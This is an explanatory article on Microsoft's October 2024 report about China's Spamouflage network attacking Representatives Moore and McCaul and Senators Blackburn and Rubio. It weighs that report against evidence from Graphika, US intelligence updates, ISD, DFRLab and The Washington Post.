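# Microsoft's October 2024 report on Chinese influence operations against US congressional candidates

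## Spamouflage and Microsoft's tracking of it up to August 2024

On 23 October 2024, two weeks before the US elections, Microsoft reported that a Chinese network of fake social media accounts had attacked four Republican members of Congress: Representatives Barry Moore of Alabama and Michael McCaul of Texas, and Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Marco Rubio of Florida. All but Rubio were up for re-election. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) deals mostly with Russia and Iran and covers this finding in about a page.

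Most researchers call the network Spamouflage. It is an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion in which the organizers hide their identity. By October 2024 researchers had followed it for five years, and it had usually reached almost nobody.

### MTAC and its election reports

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) tracks and reports on influence operations by foreign states. Clint Watts was its general manager in October 2024, according to Microsoft. MTAC published five reports on foreign activity around the 2024 elections, none of them mainly about China. They came out on 8 November 2023 and on 17 April, 9 August, 17 September and 23 October 2024.

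MTAC took its terms from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. ODNI defines election influence as any foreign government effort, open or hidden, to affect an election, including its candidates and voters' preferences. Election interference is the subset of these efforts aimed at the technical side of an election, such as voter registration. MTAC reported election influence by Spamouflage but no interference.

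Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), the first report in the series, stated that Beijing had put little effort into the 2020 presidential race and had carried out "light influence activity" in the 2022 midterms. Some China-affiliated accounts were posting inflammatory material about American candidates, but they had small followings. MTAC argued that congressional races offer a foreign government less than the presidency does and are particularly hard to influence from abroad, because an operator would have to understand local voters and candidates in hundreds of districts. Eleven months later, it was reporting Chinese influence campaigns in down-ballot races like these.

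### How the network works

Spamouflage has been active since at least 2017, according to *Pro-CCP ‘Spamouflage’ network pivoting to focus on US Presidential Election* (Thomas, 2024), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, gave it that name in 2019 because it camouflaged political posts by mixing them with unrelated spam. Google's security firm Mandiant calls it Dragonbridge, Recorded Future (2024) calls it Empire Dragon, and Microsoft changed its label from Storm-1376 to Taizi Flood between April and August 2024.

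Spamouflage operates across more than 175 websites and 58 languages, according to *Same targets, new playbooks*, Microsoft's April 2024 report on East Asia. A few accounts post original material and many more repost it to make a message appear to have support.

*Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024), by the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines a group of X accounts that closely resembled Spamouflage. In the year to 18 July 2024, ten accounts produced the content and 165 automated ones spread it. Most of the automated accounts served a single originator. The busiest originator received 1,938 reposts and quote-posts from them. Views were modest, averaging 4,065 per post for one originator and 956 for another, though a single post passed 44,000.

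DFRLab thought the operators had probably bought the accounts from vendors. Several account names included the tag "fo", a promise to follow back any new follower. Sellers use the tag to build up an account before sale. Vendors also charge more for old accounts, and one of these dated from 2011, when it reposted technology news. It resumed posting in April 2024, this time with Chinese narratives.

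The network's posts were crude for years. *Pro-CCP Spamouflage campaign experiments with new tactics targeting the US* (Thomas, 2024) describes early images that looked as if they had been made in a basic paint program, with several paragraphs of Mandarin beside a picture or two. The network added videos with automated voiceovers around mid-2020 and AI-generated pictures by 2023. None of these formats seems to have drawn many likes, replies or shares from real users. DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* quotes Ben Nimmo, who led threat intelligence at Meta, as calling Spamouflage the largest known covert influence operation, "though unsuccessful".

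### The link to the Ministry of Public Security

In its April and August 2024 election reports, MTAC linked Spamouflage to the Chinese Communist Party. In October, it linked the network more specifically to the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police ministry, but did not explain why. The public evidence for this link comes mainly from two disclosures in 2023.

In April of that year US prosecutors charged 34 officers of the ministry with harassing Chinese dissidents in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged with Perpetrating*, describes a unit in Beijing called the 912 Special Project Working Group. Prosecutors alleged that its members ran thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites, some of them posing as Americans, and that ministry headquarters chose the topics. Investigators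 had obtained a guide for new members that covered temporary email addresses and ways to avoid the appearance of "flooding" a platform. The unit allegedly rewarded officers who ran several personas without being detected. The defendants remained at large, and the announcement does not mention Spamouflage.

Meta supplied the second piece of evidence in August. After the company removed thousands of accounts and pages, Rosen (2023) wrote in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that it could now tie activity on more than 50 apps to one operation and link that operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". According to Meta's threat report, as quoted by The Washington Times (2023), the operators worked from different places across China but appeared to receive their internet access and content from a central source. Meta's finding carries weight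 because a platform can see things about its accounts that outside researchers cannot, but Rosen did not name the ministry or a unit.

There is good evidence that Spamouflage is a single operation and that people with ties to the Chinese police take part in it. The claim that the 912 group runs it is an inference from similar methods and targets. Jack Stubbs of Graphika said in August 2023 that open-source evidence pointed to the group, but only with limited confidence. In 2019, Graphika had concluded that work this poor was unlikely to come from a state. A Chinese government spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, denied any involvement.

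### From 2020 to the fake Trump supporters

In 2020 the network posted English-language videos attacking Donald Trump but rarely mentioned the US election directly, according to Graphika's account in Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024). This fits US intelligence's conclusion that the Chinese government considered trying to change the result of the presidential election but decided against it because the risk of exposure was too great.

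The agencies reached a different judgment about the 2022 midterms. In a declassified assessment that ODNI (2023) released on 18 December 2023, they concluded that China had "tacitly approved" efforts to influence a handful of races involving members of both parties. CNN's Katie Bo Lillis reported that they held this judgment with high confidence. CBS News' *China showed "greater willingness" to influence U.S. midterm elections in 2022* reports the agencies' explanation that Chinese officials thought they were under less scrutiny than in a presidential year and expected milder retaliation than they had feared in 2020. The officials also believed that Congress would stay hostile to Beijing whichever party controlled it, which may help explain why the efforts involved both parties.

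Beyond this tacit approval, the agencies saw no sign that any foreign leader had directed a campaign on the scale of Russia's in 2016. They did not name the races. *China Tried to Shape the Outcome of 2022 Midterm Elections*, from NTD, an outlet strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, quotes a passage about one Senate candidate whom China "covertly" denigrated through inauthentic accounts, but the public text does not name the candidate.

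Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub traced Spamouflage's attacks on Senator Marco Rubio back to his 2022 re-election campaign. The attacks then apparently paused for almost two years (Linvill and Warren, 2024, *Hub Brief*). Reporting on their work, Jessica Lyons of The Register described a flood of posts about the "unhinged" senator around the 2022 vote. SC Media noted that one false story about a feud between Rubio and Trump mistakenly referred to Ted Cruz, a senator from Texas.

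The network was probably active more widely that autumn. In *Network of Inauthentic Twitter Accounts Spreads Polarizing Content Ahead of U.S. Midterm*, Eib found at least 165 accounts (not the same 165 that DFRLab later counted) that posed as Americans of both parties. About a third posted directly about the midterms, and 60 per cent disparaged both sides. Eib linked the accounts to Spamouflage only because they resembled it.

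Over the following two years, the subject matter shifted from general praise of China to disputes within the US. Fortune (2024) lists gun control, crime, race relations and US support for Israel among the new topics, and also describes large numbers of accounts built to look American. Most of these accounts reached no one. On 1 April 2024, Thomas reported for ISD on four exceptions, which were X accounts posing convincingly as Trump supporters, a tactic ISD named "MAGAflage".

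These four accounts joined "follow trains", in which users agree to follow one another, and built up a real pro-Trump audience without relying on the rest of the network to boost them. One had started in 2020 as an ordinary Spamouflage account, smearing Hong Kong protesters in Mandarin. It stopped posting in April 2022 and returned in May 2023, writing in English except for one reply to the Trump campaign in Mandarin. By the end of that month, its posts were getting dozens of likes and replies.

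Another of the four accounts claimed to belong to a 43-year-old "patriot" in Los Angeles and used photographs from a Danish man's travel blog. ISD identified it because it had copied posts word for word from known Spamouflage accounts. In February 2024 it shared a video from the Russian state broadcaster RT with false claims about the CIA and a neo-Nazi in Ukraine. The American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones shared it with his followers. The original post received more than 416,000 views, and Jones's received another 365,000. Thomas judged from the account's spelling and grammar mistakes that a person was writing its posts without AI tools.

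Four accounts are very few for an operation with thousands, and Thomas warned against overstating their importance. A similar experiment had already failed, with almost all of the engagement coming from other Spamouflage accounts. Its three accounts, two of them apparently from the "fo" family that DFRLab would study in July, had turned in mid-2023 to vitriolic posts about drag queens, drugs and guns, aimed at the American right. But they were fiercely hostile to Israel, which put them entirely at odds with that audience, and some of their posts were openly antisemitic, including one that approved of Hitler. The October 2024 posts about Moore would also contain antisemitic language.

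### What Microsoft had found about AI

MTAC had tracked Chinese operations' use of generative AI since at least 2023. That September, Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* described China-affiliated accounts posting AI-generated pictures on subjects such as gun violence. These pictures were more eye-catching than the awkward drawings and stock-photo collages of earlier campaigns. The operators most likely made them with diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise from it.

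A month earlier, when wildfires burned parts of Maui, Hawaii, Spamouflage had spread the claim that the US government started them to test a "weather weapon". The network posted the text in at least 31 languages, with AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses.

Its most ambitious use of AI came in Taiwan's election of 13 January 2024. *Same targets, new playbooks* sets out several kinds of material:

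- On election day Spamouflage posted audio in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics maker Foxconn, seemed to endorse one of the candidates. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. Microsoft judged the voice likely to be AI-generated. YouTube acted on the clips before many people had heard them.
- A series of AI-generated memes accused William Lai, the candidate of the governing Democratic Progressive Party, of embezzlement and counted down the days to the party's removal from power. The captions used the simplified characters of mainland China, which Taiwanese readers do not use.
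- Videos with AI-generated newsreaders, made with a tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, became more frequent. Spamouflage had used such presenters since at least February 2023.

MTAC had not previously seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. Lai still won. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*, which summarised the East Asia findings, reported little evidence that China's AI content in the United States and elsewhere had swayed opinion.

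Microsoft's second election report, *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), followed two weeks later. In it, MTAC treated the use of AI as what set China's methods apart from Russia's, and named Spamouflage among the most prolific users. Across countries, fake news stories carrying the stolen logo of a real outlet drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video MTAC had assessed. The AI content that did deceive people tended to be a small addition to genuine footage, or audio that someone heard in private with nobody there to question it. MTAC expected fakes of little-known people to be more dangerous than fakes of presidential candidates, whom voters have seen many times. Its example was a local election worker, though a first-time House candidate would presumably be just as easy to fake.

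Microsoft's assessment was firmer by August. *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) refers to a Russian and a Chinese actor that had used generative AI "with limited to no impact". Nearly every group MTAC followed had tried it, but many had recently gone back to older methods: simple edits, real material with a false description, and trusted logos on false information.

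From late April to late May 2024, Spamouflage used hundreds of accounts to inflame the pro-Palestinian protests at US universities. Some posed as students and copied directions to demonstrations from real users' posts. Others posted left-wing messages in right-wing groups, and MTAC could not tell whether this was a provocation or a mistake about the audience. A second Chinese-linked actor, which Microsoft calls Storm-1852, had more success with short videos mocking President Biden, some of which got hundreds of thousands of views. In September, Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) attributed this to Storm-1852's operators answering comments, running polls and reacting to news within hours, while Spamouflage still relied on mass posting across platforms.

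## What Graphika, US intelligence and The Washington Post found first, September to October 2024

In the seven weeks before Microsoft's October report, Graphika, the US intelligence agencies and The Washington Post each published findings on Chinese activity around the elections. Graphika studied accounts that posed as American voters. The agencies disclosed that China was targeting congressional candidates but did not name them. Only the Post named members of Congress whom Spamouflage had attacked.

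### Fake voters on X and TikTok

Graphika was the first to publish, releasing *The #Americans* on 3 September 2024. The report describes 15 X accounts and one TikTok account whose operators claimed to be US citizens or campaigners for causes such as peace and human rights. It also covers the Harlan Report, a fake conservative news outlet with accounts on several platforms.

The X accounts displayed US flags and soldiers and repeatedly used the hashtag #American. At least five claimed outright to belong to voters, soldiers or people who loved America but had lost faith in its government. One supposed anti-war activist stopped posting for three weeks in 2023, then blamed a relapse of depression and said a doctor had advised rest.

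Graphika tied the accounts to Spamouflage for several reasons. The accounts posted cartoons and videos that Graphika, ISD, Microsoft and Recorded Future had each attributed to the network. They also reshared the same posts from one another and from the wider network, and timed their posts with Spamouflage assets on other platforms, which is stronger evidence because anyone can repost a cartoon. An X community called "NO WAR" had 25 members, 11 of them among Graphika's 15 accounts.

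Some operators also slipped into Chinese. A self-described journalism student with "no home in America" posted the Chinese words for a utility bill twice in a row and later deleted them. Another account shared a link with a Chinese caption that X had very likely generated automatically, which suggests that the operator had set X or the whole device to Chinese. These slips show an operator's language but not their employer, so they are weaker evidence than the shared material.

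One account, "Common fireman", had a US flag as its profile picture. It had earlier posted in Korean as Deep Red, a pro-China media persona that Graphika had tracked since 2020. Graphika had not previously seen Spamouflage rebrand an established persona as American.

The Harlan Report's X account also changed identity, presenting itself within 15 months as a military veteran in New York, a 29-year-old Trump supporter and a 31-year-old Republican influencer in Florida. Two details linked it to Spamouflage. In June 2023 the account posted, and later deleted, a cartoon attacking Yan Limeng, a Chinese virologist whom the network often targets. It also used a profile picture, probably AI-generated, of a face that appeared in a Spamouflage-linked video about Biden.

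That face is the most specific example of AI use in Graphika's findings. The firm also judged that some of the accounts' political content was "almost certainly" AI-generated, which on its scale means a probability of 95 to 99 per cent. It did not say how much of the content this covered.

Graphika attributed Spamouflage as a whole to Chinese state-linked actors with high confidence, based partly on assessments from industry partners. It was more careful about individual accounts. A TikTok account that first belonged to a "pure patriotic girl" and then became Abby News had posted identical or nearly identical videos to the Harlan Report's, with the two accounts posting within hours of each other, but Graphika could not say with high confidence that the TikTok account was part of Spamouflage.

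The accounts criticized Biden most and Trump less often. They also criticized Kamala Harris after she replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, and posted about issues such as homelessness, drug abuse and the war in Gaza. Graphika did not name any congressional candidates among the targets. It concluded that the operators wanted to disparage American politicians in general, and treated the accounts as a cluster close to, but separate from, the four "MAGAflage" accounts that ISD had found in April.

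Hardly any of this content spread, except for a July TikTok video in which the Harlan Report mocked Biden. It had 1.5 million views by the time Graphika published. Jack Stubbs, Graphika's chief intelligence officer, called the accounts "one small sliver of this wider operation" in Michigan Public's *China is pushing divisive political messages online using fake U.S. voters* (2024). TikTok banned the accounts. X suspended several without explaining why, according to the Associated Press's *China-linked 'Spamouflage' network mimics Americans online to sway U.S. political debate* (2024). Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu dismissed the findings as "prejudice and malicious speculation".

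Two weeks later VOA (2024), the US government's international broadcaster, reported ten more X accounts that posed as Trump supporters. It had worked with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese firm that analyses social media. One of the ten, "Noah R. Smith", had a biography copied from a real user, Laurel R. Smith, and a cover photo with Chinese watermarks. Even if none of the accounts overlapped, ISD, Graphika and VOA had by then documented only about thirty fake American personas in a network of thousands of accounts.

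### Storm-1852 and the problem of names

On the same day as VOA's story, Microsoft published its fourth election report, which included a short description of Storm-1852 that closely fits the Harlan Report. Most Storm-1852 personas posed as conservatives who were voting for Trump, though a handful made anti-Trump content. The group's short videos criticized the Biden administration and the Harris campaign. After the first attempt on Trump's life in July, the personas immediately began reposting claims that Democrats were involved, and four to five hours later they released their own videos, cut from news footage. Some of the group's assets then disappeared from social media "following reports of its activity".

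The Harlan Report also recut news footage into short videos, supported Trump and mocked Biden. It lost its TikTok account around 3 September, when Graphika's report came out. But neither Microsoft nor Graphika says the Harlan Report belonged to Storm-1852, so the connection is only an inference. Many TikTok accounts recut news footage, and Microsoft did not say which reports it meant.

If the inference is right, Graphika counted as Spamouflage an outlet that Microsoft attributed to another actor. This can happen without either firm making a mistake, because outside researchers rarely see who operates an account and so group accounts by the traces they leave. Graphika relied on shared material, such as the deleted cartoon and the reused face. Microsoft's description emphasises behaviour, especially Storm-1852's hands-on approach to building an audience. A skilled team that used Spamouflage's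 pictures but worked differently would look like part of the network to Graphika and like a separate actor to Microsoft.

Microsoft had made a similar distinction since at least April. SiliconANGLE (2024) described two campaigns in Microsoft's findings that month, one by fake accounts that asked questions to gauge voters' opinions and another by Spamouflage. In July, DFRLab did not make this distinction and cited Microsoft's finding about conservative personas who polled other users as an example of Spamouflage's evolving tactics.

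How successful Spamouflage appears depends on which activity is attributed to it. Graphika attributes to it a video that had 1.5 million views in the summer of 2024. If that video belongs to Storm-1852 instead, Spamouflage's record that year is much weaker. Microsoft's October report covers only Spamouflage in its section on China and does not mention Storm-1852.

### What the intelligence agencies disclosed

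In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024), released on 6 September, US intelligence agencies judged that China was "focused on influencing down-ballot races" and was still not trying to influence the presidential race. They knew of attempts aimed at candidates whom Beijing saw as particularly threatening to its core security interests.

The agencies explained this focus by saying that Beijing saw Washington as largely hostile whoever held power, and had long cultivated state and local officials instead. That outlook probably made some down-ballot races more interesting to Beijing. The update also mentions small-scale Chinese efforts on social media to stir up arguments and spread negative stories about both parties, but it lists them separately from the attempts to influence particular races. A reader in early September could not have known whether the attempts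 to influence races involved fake accounts.

The next update, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), released on 23 September, covered AI. It said Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. It said China was using AI to improve its image abroad and inflame disputes within the US, "but not for any specific operations targeting U.S. election outcomes". The agencies gave the examples of pro-China operators using AI-generated newsreaders, and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, to sow division over drug use, immigration and abortion.

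ODNI added that its judgments about China had not changed since 6 September. Together, the two updates mean the agencies believed China was trying to influence down-ballot races but had not seen it use AI to do so. This need not conflict with Graphika's finding of AI content about Biden, Trump and Harris. The agencies did not think China was trying to decide the presidential race, so they could treat such content as an effort to divide Americans. Their statement covers only what they had seen by late September, and Microsoft dates the campaign against McCaul to mid-October.

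At the 23 September briefing, an ODNI official called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to Connecticut Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024). The official said foreign operators faced three obstacles: getting around the safeguards in commercial AI tools without detection, developing sophisticated models of their own, and getting the resulting material to the right audience. Finding an audience had always been Spamouflage's greatest weakness, and better AI-generated images would not have helped much with it.

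On 7 October the agencies addressed congressional races again. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) states that China was seeking to influence races with candidates of any party whom Beijing perceived as a threat to its core interests, "especially in relation to Taiwan". The update does not give the number of races, but officials told reporters that China had focused on candidates in "tens" of them, according to ABC News' *Intelligence officials say US adversaries are targeting congressional races with disinformation*. The September update had left China's method open, but at the October briefing officials described China as "denigrating particular candidates with a range of social media and other online influence activities", according to The Cipher Brief (2024).

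"Tens" of races is far more than the "handful" the agencies had reported for 2022, but both words are vague and nobody outside government could check either. ODNI published no accounts, posts or names. Candidates may have known more than the public did, because intelligence officials often brief the targets of foreign operations in private. Officials would not say how many briefings they had given, only that there were three times as many as in the previous election cycle, a figure that covered operations by all foreign countries. Semafor's *Microsoft names Republicans targeted by China-backed influence campaigns* notes that officials had not revealed which candidates Beijing was targeting.

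One more update, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), dated 21 October, appeared before Microsoft's report. It predicted that China would probably react opportunistically to events after the vote, and had nothing new on congressional races.

### Tracing the network from one account

On 10 October, The Washington Post (2024) published the first detailed public evidence about an individual candidate. Its reporters found that Spamouflage accounts on X had singled out Barry Moore. One account called him "a Jewish dog", and posts claimed that Jewish backers had won him his primary. Moore, who is not Jewish, had supported numerous efforts to impose sanctions on Chinese officials.

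The reporters built their sample of the network in four steps, using data from the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit:

1. They began with a single seed account that ISD had identified as part of Spamouflage. It had posted content identical to that of an account which the US Justice Department had linked to China's Ministry of Public Security.
2. They searched for accounts that had retweeted the seed at least five times.
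3. They looked for other accounts that the same retweeters had repeatedly promoted.
4. They ran this process twice and kept the accounts that actively promoted one another and were already on a list of suspected Spamouflage accounts.

The reporters found 140 accounts this way. Fourteen mostly posted original material, 118 mostly retweeted, and the other eight did both. The reporters had adapted their method from DFRLab, which found much the same division of labour in July, though it had started from posts about the attempt on Trump's life.

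Hardly anyone saw the network's original posts, so an account that retweeted them repeatedly is unlikely to have come across them by chance. The repeated retweets therefore suggest a link between the accounts, although a retweet is normally poor evidence of one because people often retweet strangers.

The last step guards against including innocent users, but it also limits the sample to accounts that somebody already suspected. The sources for identifying them included ISD, DFRLab and the Justice Department, so The Washington Post built on those earlier findings and did not confirm them independently. The method would also tend to miss convincing personas with their own audience, such as the MAGAflage accounts, because they did not need the rest of the network to retweet them. The link to the ministry depends on the seed account, since the other 139 accounts were connected to it by retweets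 and earlier suspicion.

The 140 accounts had published more than 19,000 posts between 1 January 2023 and 7 October 2024. About 75 posts (roughly 0.4 per cent) were about Moore, and more than 1,100 (about 6 per cent) were about the presidential candidates.

Moore was a minor subject for these accounts over the period as a whole. The percentage is a poor measure of how heavily they targeted him in the summer and autumn of 2024, because the total includes more than a year of posts from before the campaign that Microsoft dates to July at the earliest. It also excludes other platforms, and Graphika counts more than 40 on which Spamouflage is active. The reporters did not publish comparable counts for other members of Congress, so the figure cannot show whether Moore received more attention than his colleagues. Kenton Thibaut of DFRLab told them that China was moving from birdshot to "a narrowly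 tailored sniper approach", but with 0.4 per cent of posts about Moore, the main example, most of the network's activity was still broadly scattered.

The antisemitism went well beyond Moore. Since 1 July the accounts had published more than 230 posts that mentioned Jews, and about 15 per cent of the network's posts about Jews referred to Moore. Days before the story appeared, VOA and Doublethink Lab had reported more than 30 X posts from China-linked networks with antisemitic conspiracy theories, some of which questioned the integrity of both presidential candidates, according to ANI's *China uses spam networks to influence US Presidential Elections*. Moore seems to have been a convenient name to attach to a theme the network was already pushing.

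Intelligence officials said that support for Taiwan appeared to drive China's interest in lower-level races, but the posts quoted about Moore concern Jews and Israel. The posts would fit that explanation if the operators chose candidates for their positions on China and then attacked them over whatever seemed likely to anger Americans. The posts also seem unlikely to have been an attempt to change who won. Moore had won a tight primary, but the Cook Political Report, which rates congressional races, did not consider the seat competitive.

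The posts about presidential candidates favoured neither party, which matches the intelligence agencies' view that China was not backing anyone for president. The posts included false claims that an assassin had killed Trump and that Biden was secretly dead.

The Washington Post also found that weekly views of the network's posts had risen from under 60,000 in late 2023 to 300,000, an average of a little over 2,000 for each of its 140 accounts. By comparison, Elon Musk's interview with Trump in August got 275 million views. The Post did not say how many of the network's views came from its own accounts, or how many people saw the posts about Moore. Chinese propaganda did far worse on YouTube. Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence told a conference that month that about 70 per cent of some 900,000 Chinese propaganda videos the company had removed had fewer than 100 views, and that the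 rest had none, The Cipher Brief reported.

Marco Rubio was the other member of Congress in the story. A Spamouflage-linked account had posted a custom-made video about a real 2011 Washington Post article on how Rubio had embellished part of his family's history. The video received at least 8,885 views. The reporters did not describe it as AI-generated.

X had removed a handful of the network's accounts in early or mid-September and left many more online. It suspended two others, including one that had posted frequently about Moore, after the reporters asked about posts they planned to quote. Thirteen days later, Microsoft attributed its own findings about Moore to "at least one" Spamouflage asset but did not name the account.

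## The report of 23 October 2024: four campaigns and the evidence for them

MTAC described four campaigns in its October report, including the attacks on Moore. According to Microsoft, Spamouflage began criticizing several Republican politicians in July 2024 and stepped up its efforts in September. The report gives much more detail about some targets than others.

| Target | Timing | Accounts | Message | Reach |
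|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry Moore | No separate date | At least one | Attacks on his support for Israel, often in antisemitic language | Some engagement from real users |
| Marco Rubio | Same period as Moore | About two dozen | Corruption | No information |
| Marsha Blackburn | From late September | No number | Criticism, then support for her opponent | "Virtually no authentic engagement" |
| Michael McCaul | From mid-October | A handful, plus assets on other websites | Abuse of power, insider trading | No information |

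### The four campaigns

The campaign against Moore is the only one in which Microsoft reported a response from real users. Microsoft gave no numbers, so the response could have been anything from a few likes to several thousand. Other Spamouflage accounts also spread the posts.

The July starting date probably refers to the campaign against Moore. The campaigns against Blackburn and McCaul began later, and Linvill and Warren found that the attacks on Rubio resumed only in September, at a much lower rate than in 2022. The Washington Post also found the network posting hateful material about Jews on X in July and August. Microsoft, however, placed the Rubio posts in the same period as the Moore posts and described the attacks on Rubio as intermittent since the run-up to the 2022 midterms. A few stray posts about Rubio over the summer would explain this slight difference.

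Microsoft wrongly had Moore running in Alabama's Second District, which he represented at the time. A federal court had approved a new map in October 2023 that moved him into the First District. He won the Republican primary there in March 2024, beating another sitting congressman, Jerry Carl, by 51.5 to 48.5 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Barry Moore defeats incumbent Jerry Carl in the Republican primary* (2024). AP (2024) also lists him as the candidate in the First. The error has no bearing on whether Spamouflage posted about Moore, but it suggests that MTAC paid little attention to the contest. MTAC does not say whether the posts mentioned his district, his opponent or any local issue.

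The campaign against Rubio used the most accounts of the three for which Microsoft gave a number. The posts alleged corruption and connected Rubio to criticisms of the Harris campaign, though Microsoft did not explain how. Rubio's seat was not up until 2028, so the posts could not have lost him votes that November. Spamouflage had also attacked him in 2022, so a standing hostility to him is a simpler explanation than the rumours, noted by Semafor, that Trump would choose him as his running mate. Trump chose JD Vance in July, and if Linvill and Warren are right, the attacks on Rubio resumed about two months later.

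Only the Blackburn campaign had an obvious electoral purpose. By early October the accounts were also promoting her Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson, a Tennessee state legislator. The operators tagged well-known politicians, celebrities and news outlets to get attention, but hardly any real users responded.

Microsoft's text does not describe the accounts' accusations against Blackburn. Fox News quoted a post claiming that she "took $700,000 from opioid companies", a reference to campaign donations from pharmaceutical companies. The quotation may come from the report's screenshot. If so, the operators described real donations in a damaging way. They similarly used the video about a genuine newspaper article against Rubio. Operators can produce this kind of material without inventing anything or knowing much about local politics, because American critics have already done the research.

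The campaign against McCaul was about a week old when Microsoft published its report. A handful of accounts accused him of "abusing power for personal gain". On other websites, Spamouflage assets accused him of insider trading and of pushing controversial bills, and focused on his leadership of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the China Task Force. The task force had recommended more than 400 measures against the Chinese Communist Party in 2020, according to DFRLab's *Trends in China’s US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024). China sanctioned McCaul in April 2023 after he visited Taiwan. By Microsoft's description, this was the only one of the four campaigns in which the attacks touched on the target's work on China.

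### What an outsider can check

The report's China section contains one screenshot, of a post about Blackburn, and one link, to an archived page about McCaul. It has no account names, post counts or view counts. Microsoft did not describe how it found the accounts or why it believed they belonged to Spamouflage.

The Russia section of the same report is better documented. It links to two X posts of a fake Harris video and includes stills from several other videos and some view counts. MTAC attributed a video about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, to a Russian group with "moderate confidence". It gave no confidence level for any of the four Chinese campaigns.

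Researchers can have good reasons to withhold details. Naming an account brings it attention, and a full list of clues would show the operators what to change. But Graphika obscured account details in many of its screenshots and still set out its evidence that the accounts belonged to Spamouflage, and The Washington Post explained its method without publishing a list of accounts.

A reader can check the politicians' public records, the sanctions on McCaul and who was on the ballot, which reveals the mistake about Moore's district. The screenshot and the archived page show that somebody made these attacks on Blackburn and McCaul, but not who. Searching for more posts is of limited use because platforms remove them. Before Microsoft published its report, X had suspended an account that often posted about Moore.

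The claims about engagement are especially hard to check. To tell real users from fake ones, MTAC had to know which accounts belonged to the network. If it missed some, their likes and replies to the Moore posts would have looked authentic. The finding about Blackburn is less vulnerable to this error, because unidentified fake accounts could only have made the engagement look larger than it was.

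Microsoft did not state whether MTAC had checked for similar posts about other members of Congress, including Democrats. If its analysts searched only for the names of prominent critics of China, they would have found attacks on those critics and could have missed attacks on others.

Microsoft linked Spamouflage to the Ministry of Public Security without a footnote or argument. "Linked" could mean that police officers run the accounts or that contractors run them for the police. Public evidence from 2023 gives the claim some support, but it concerns the network as a whole, not the posts about the four politicians. The claim that Spamouflage attacked those politicians does not depend on the ministry's role.

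MTAC had followed Spamouflage for years, and its general description of the network matches what other researchers have found, which is a reason to take its judgment seriously. But this track record is not evidence about any particular account, and the public has little beyond MTAC's judgment to support the claims about the campaigns against Blackburn and McCaul.

### "Small-scale" and "sustained"

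On the day of the report, Microsoft (2024) also published a blog post, which Semafor attributes to Clint Watts and which differs in tone from the report. In the report's introduction, MTAC described the campaign against an unnamed Republican, evidently Blackburn, as "small-scale", a phrase that also appears in the online summary, Microsoft's *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024). Watts, by contrast, wrote of China's "sustained attempts" to influence US politics "across the board".

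These descriptions are compatible, since a small operation can last a long time. Other differences are harder to reconcile. Watts wrote that the operators had "promoted opposition candidates", but the report describes only one, Johnson. Watts also wrote that the efforts did "not always" produce high engagement, which implies that they sometimes did, but the report gives no example of this in any of the four campaigns.

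Watts named Moore, Blackburn and Rubio but left out McCaul, without explanation. Perhaps the campaign against McCaul was too recent or too small to include in a short post.

Some press coverage made the operation sound even larger. Malay Mail (2024) ran a Reuters story that began with "an army of Chinese-controlled social media bots". The report's figures add up to roughly thirty accounts for Moore, Rubio and McCaul combined, with no figure for Blackburn. Reuters also noted that Microsoft had not said how many Americans saw the posts.

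### AI in the report

Most of the report's discussion of AI concerns Russia. In mid-September, Russian-language accounts on X and Telegram posted a video in which an AI-generated voice made Harris appear to say that Trump could not "even die with dignity". The video received tens of thousands of views on X after an RT correspondent shared it. A Russian video in which an actor falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run got millions of impressions. Microsoft concluded that older, simpler techniques still had much more reach than AI. It expected AI to make up only a small part of the manipulation in the last two weeks before the election.

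In the blog post, Watts listed a video accusing Harris of illegal poaching among a series of "AI-enhanced deepfake videos" about her. But in the full report, MTAC described it as a staged interview with a man impersonating a park ranger.

Microsoft did not attribute any AI-made content to the campaigns against Moore, Rubio, Blackburn and McCaul, but the operators may still have used some. MTAC described the posts in a few sentences, showed one of them, and did not say it had tested them for AI. Short posts written by a language model are hard to tell from posts written by a person, especially one writing in a second language.

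DFRLab reported that Chinese entities were using AI tools to write and debug code, produce article titles and rephrase plagiarized text so that its source was harder to trace. If Spamouflage used AI in these ways against the four politicians, screenshots of its posts would not reveal it. Graphika had found content that was almost certainly AI-generated in other Spamouflage posts that year.

Microsoft doesn't mention AI in its account of these campaigns, which makes conspicuous AI audio or video unlikely but has little bearing on AI-written text. MTAC had reported on China's use of AI several times and discussed AI at length elsewhere in this report, so it would very probably have mentioned a cloned voice of Blackburn or a fake video of McCaul if it had found one.

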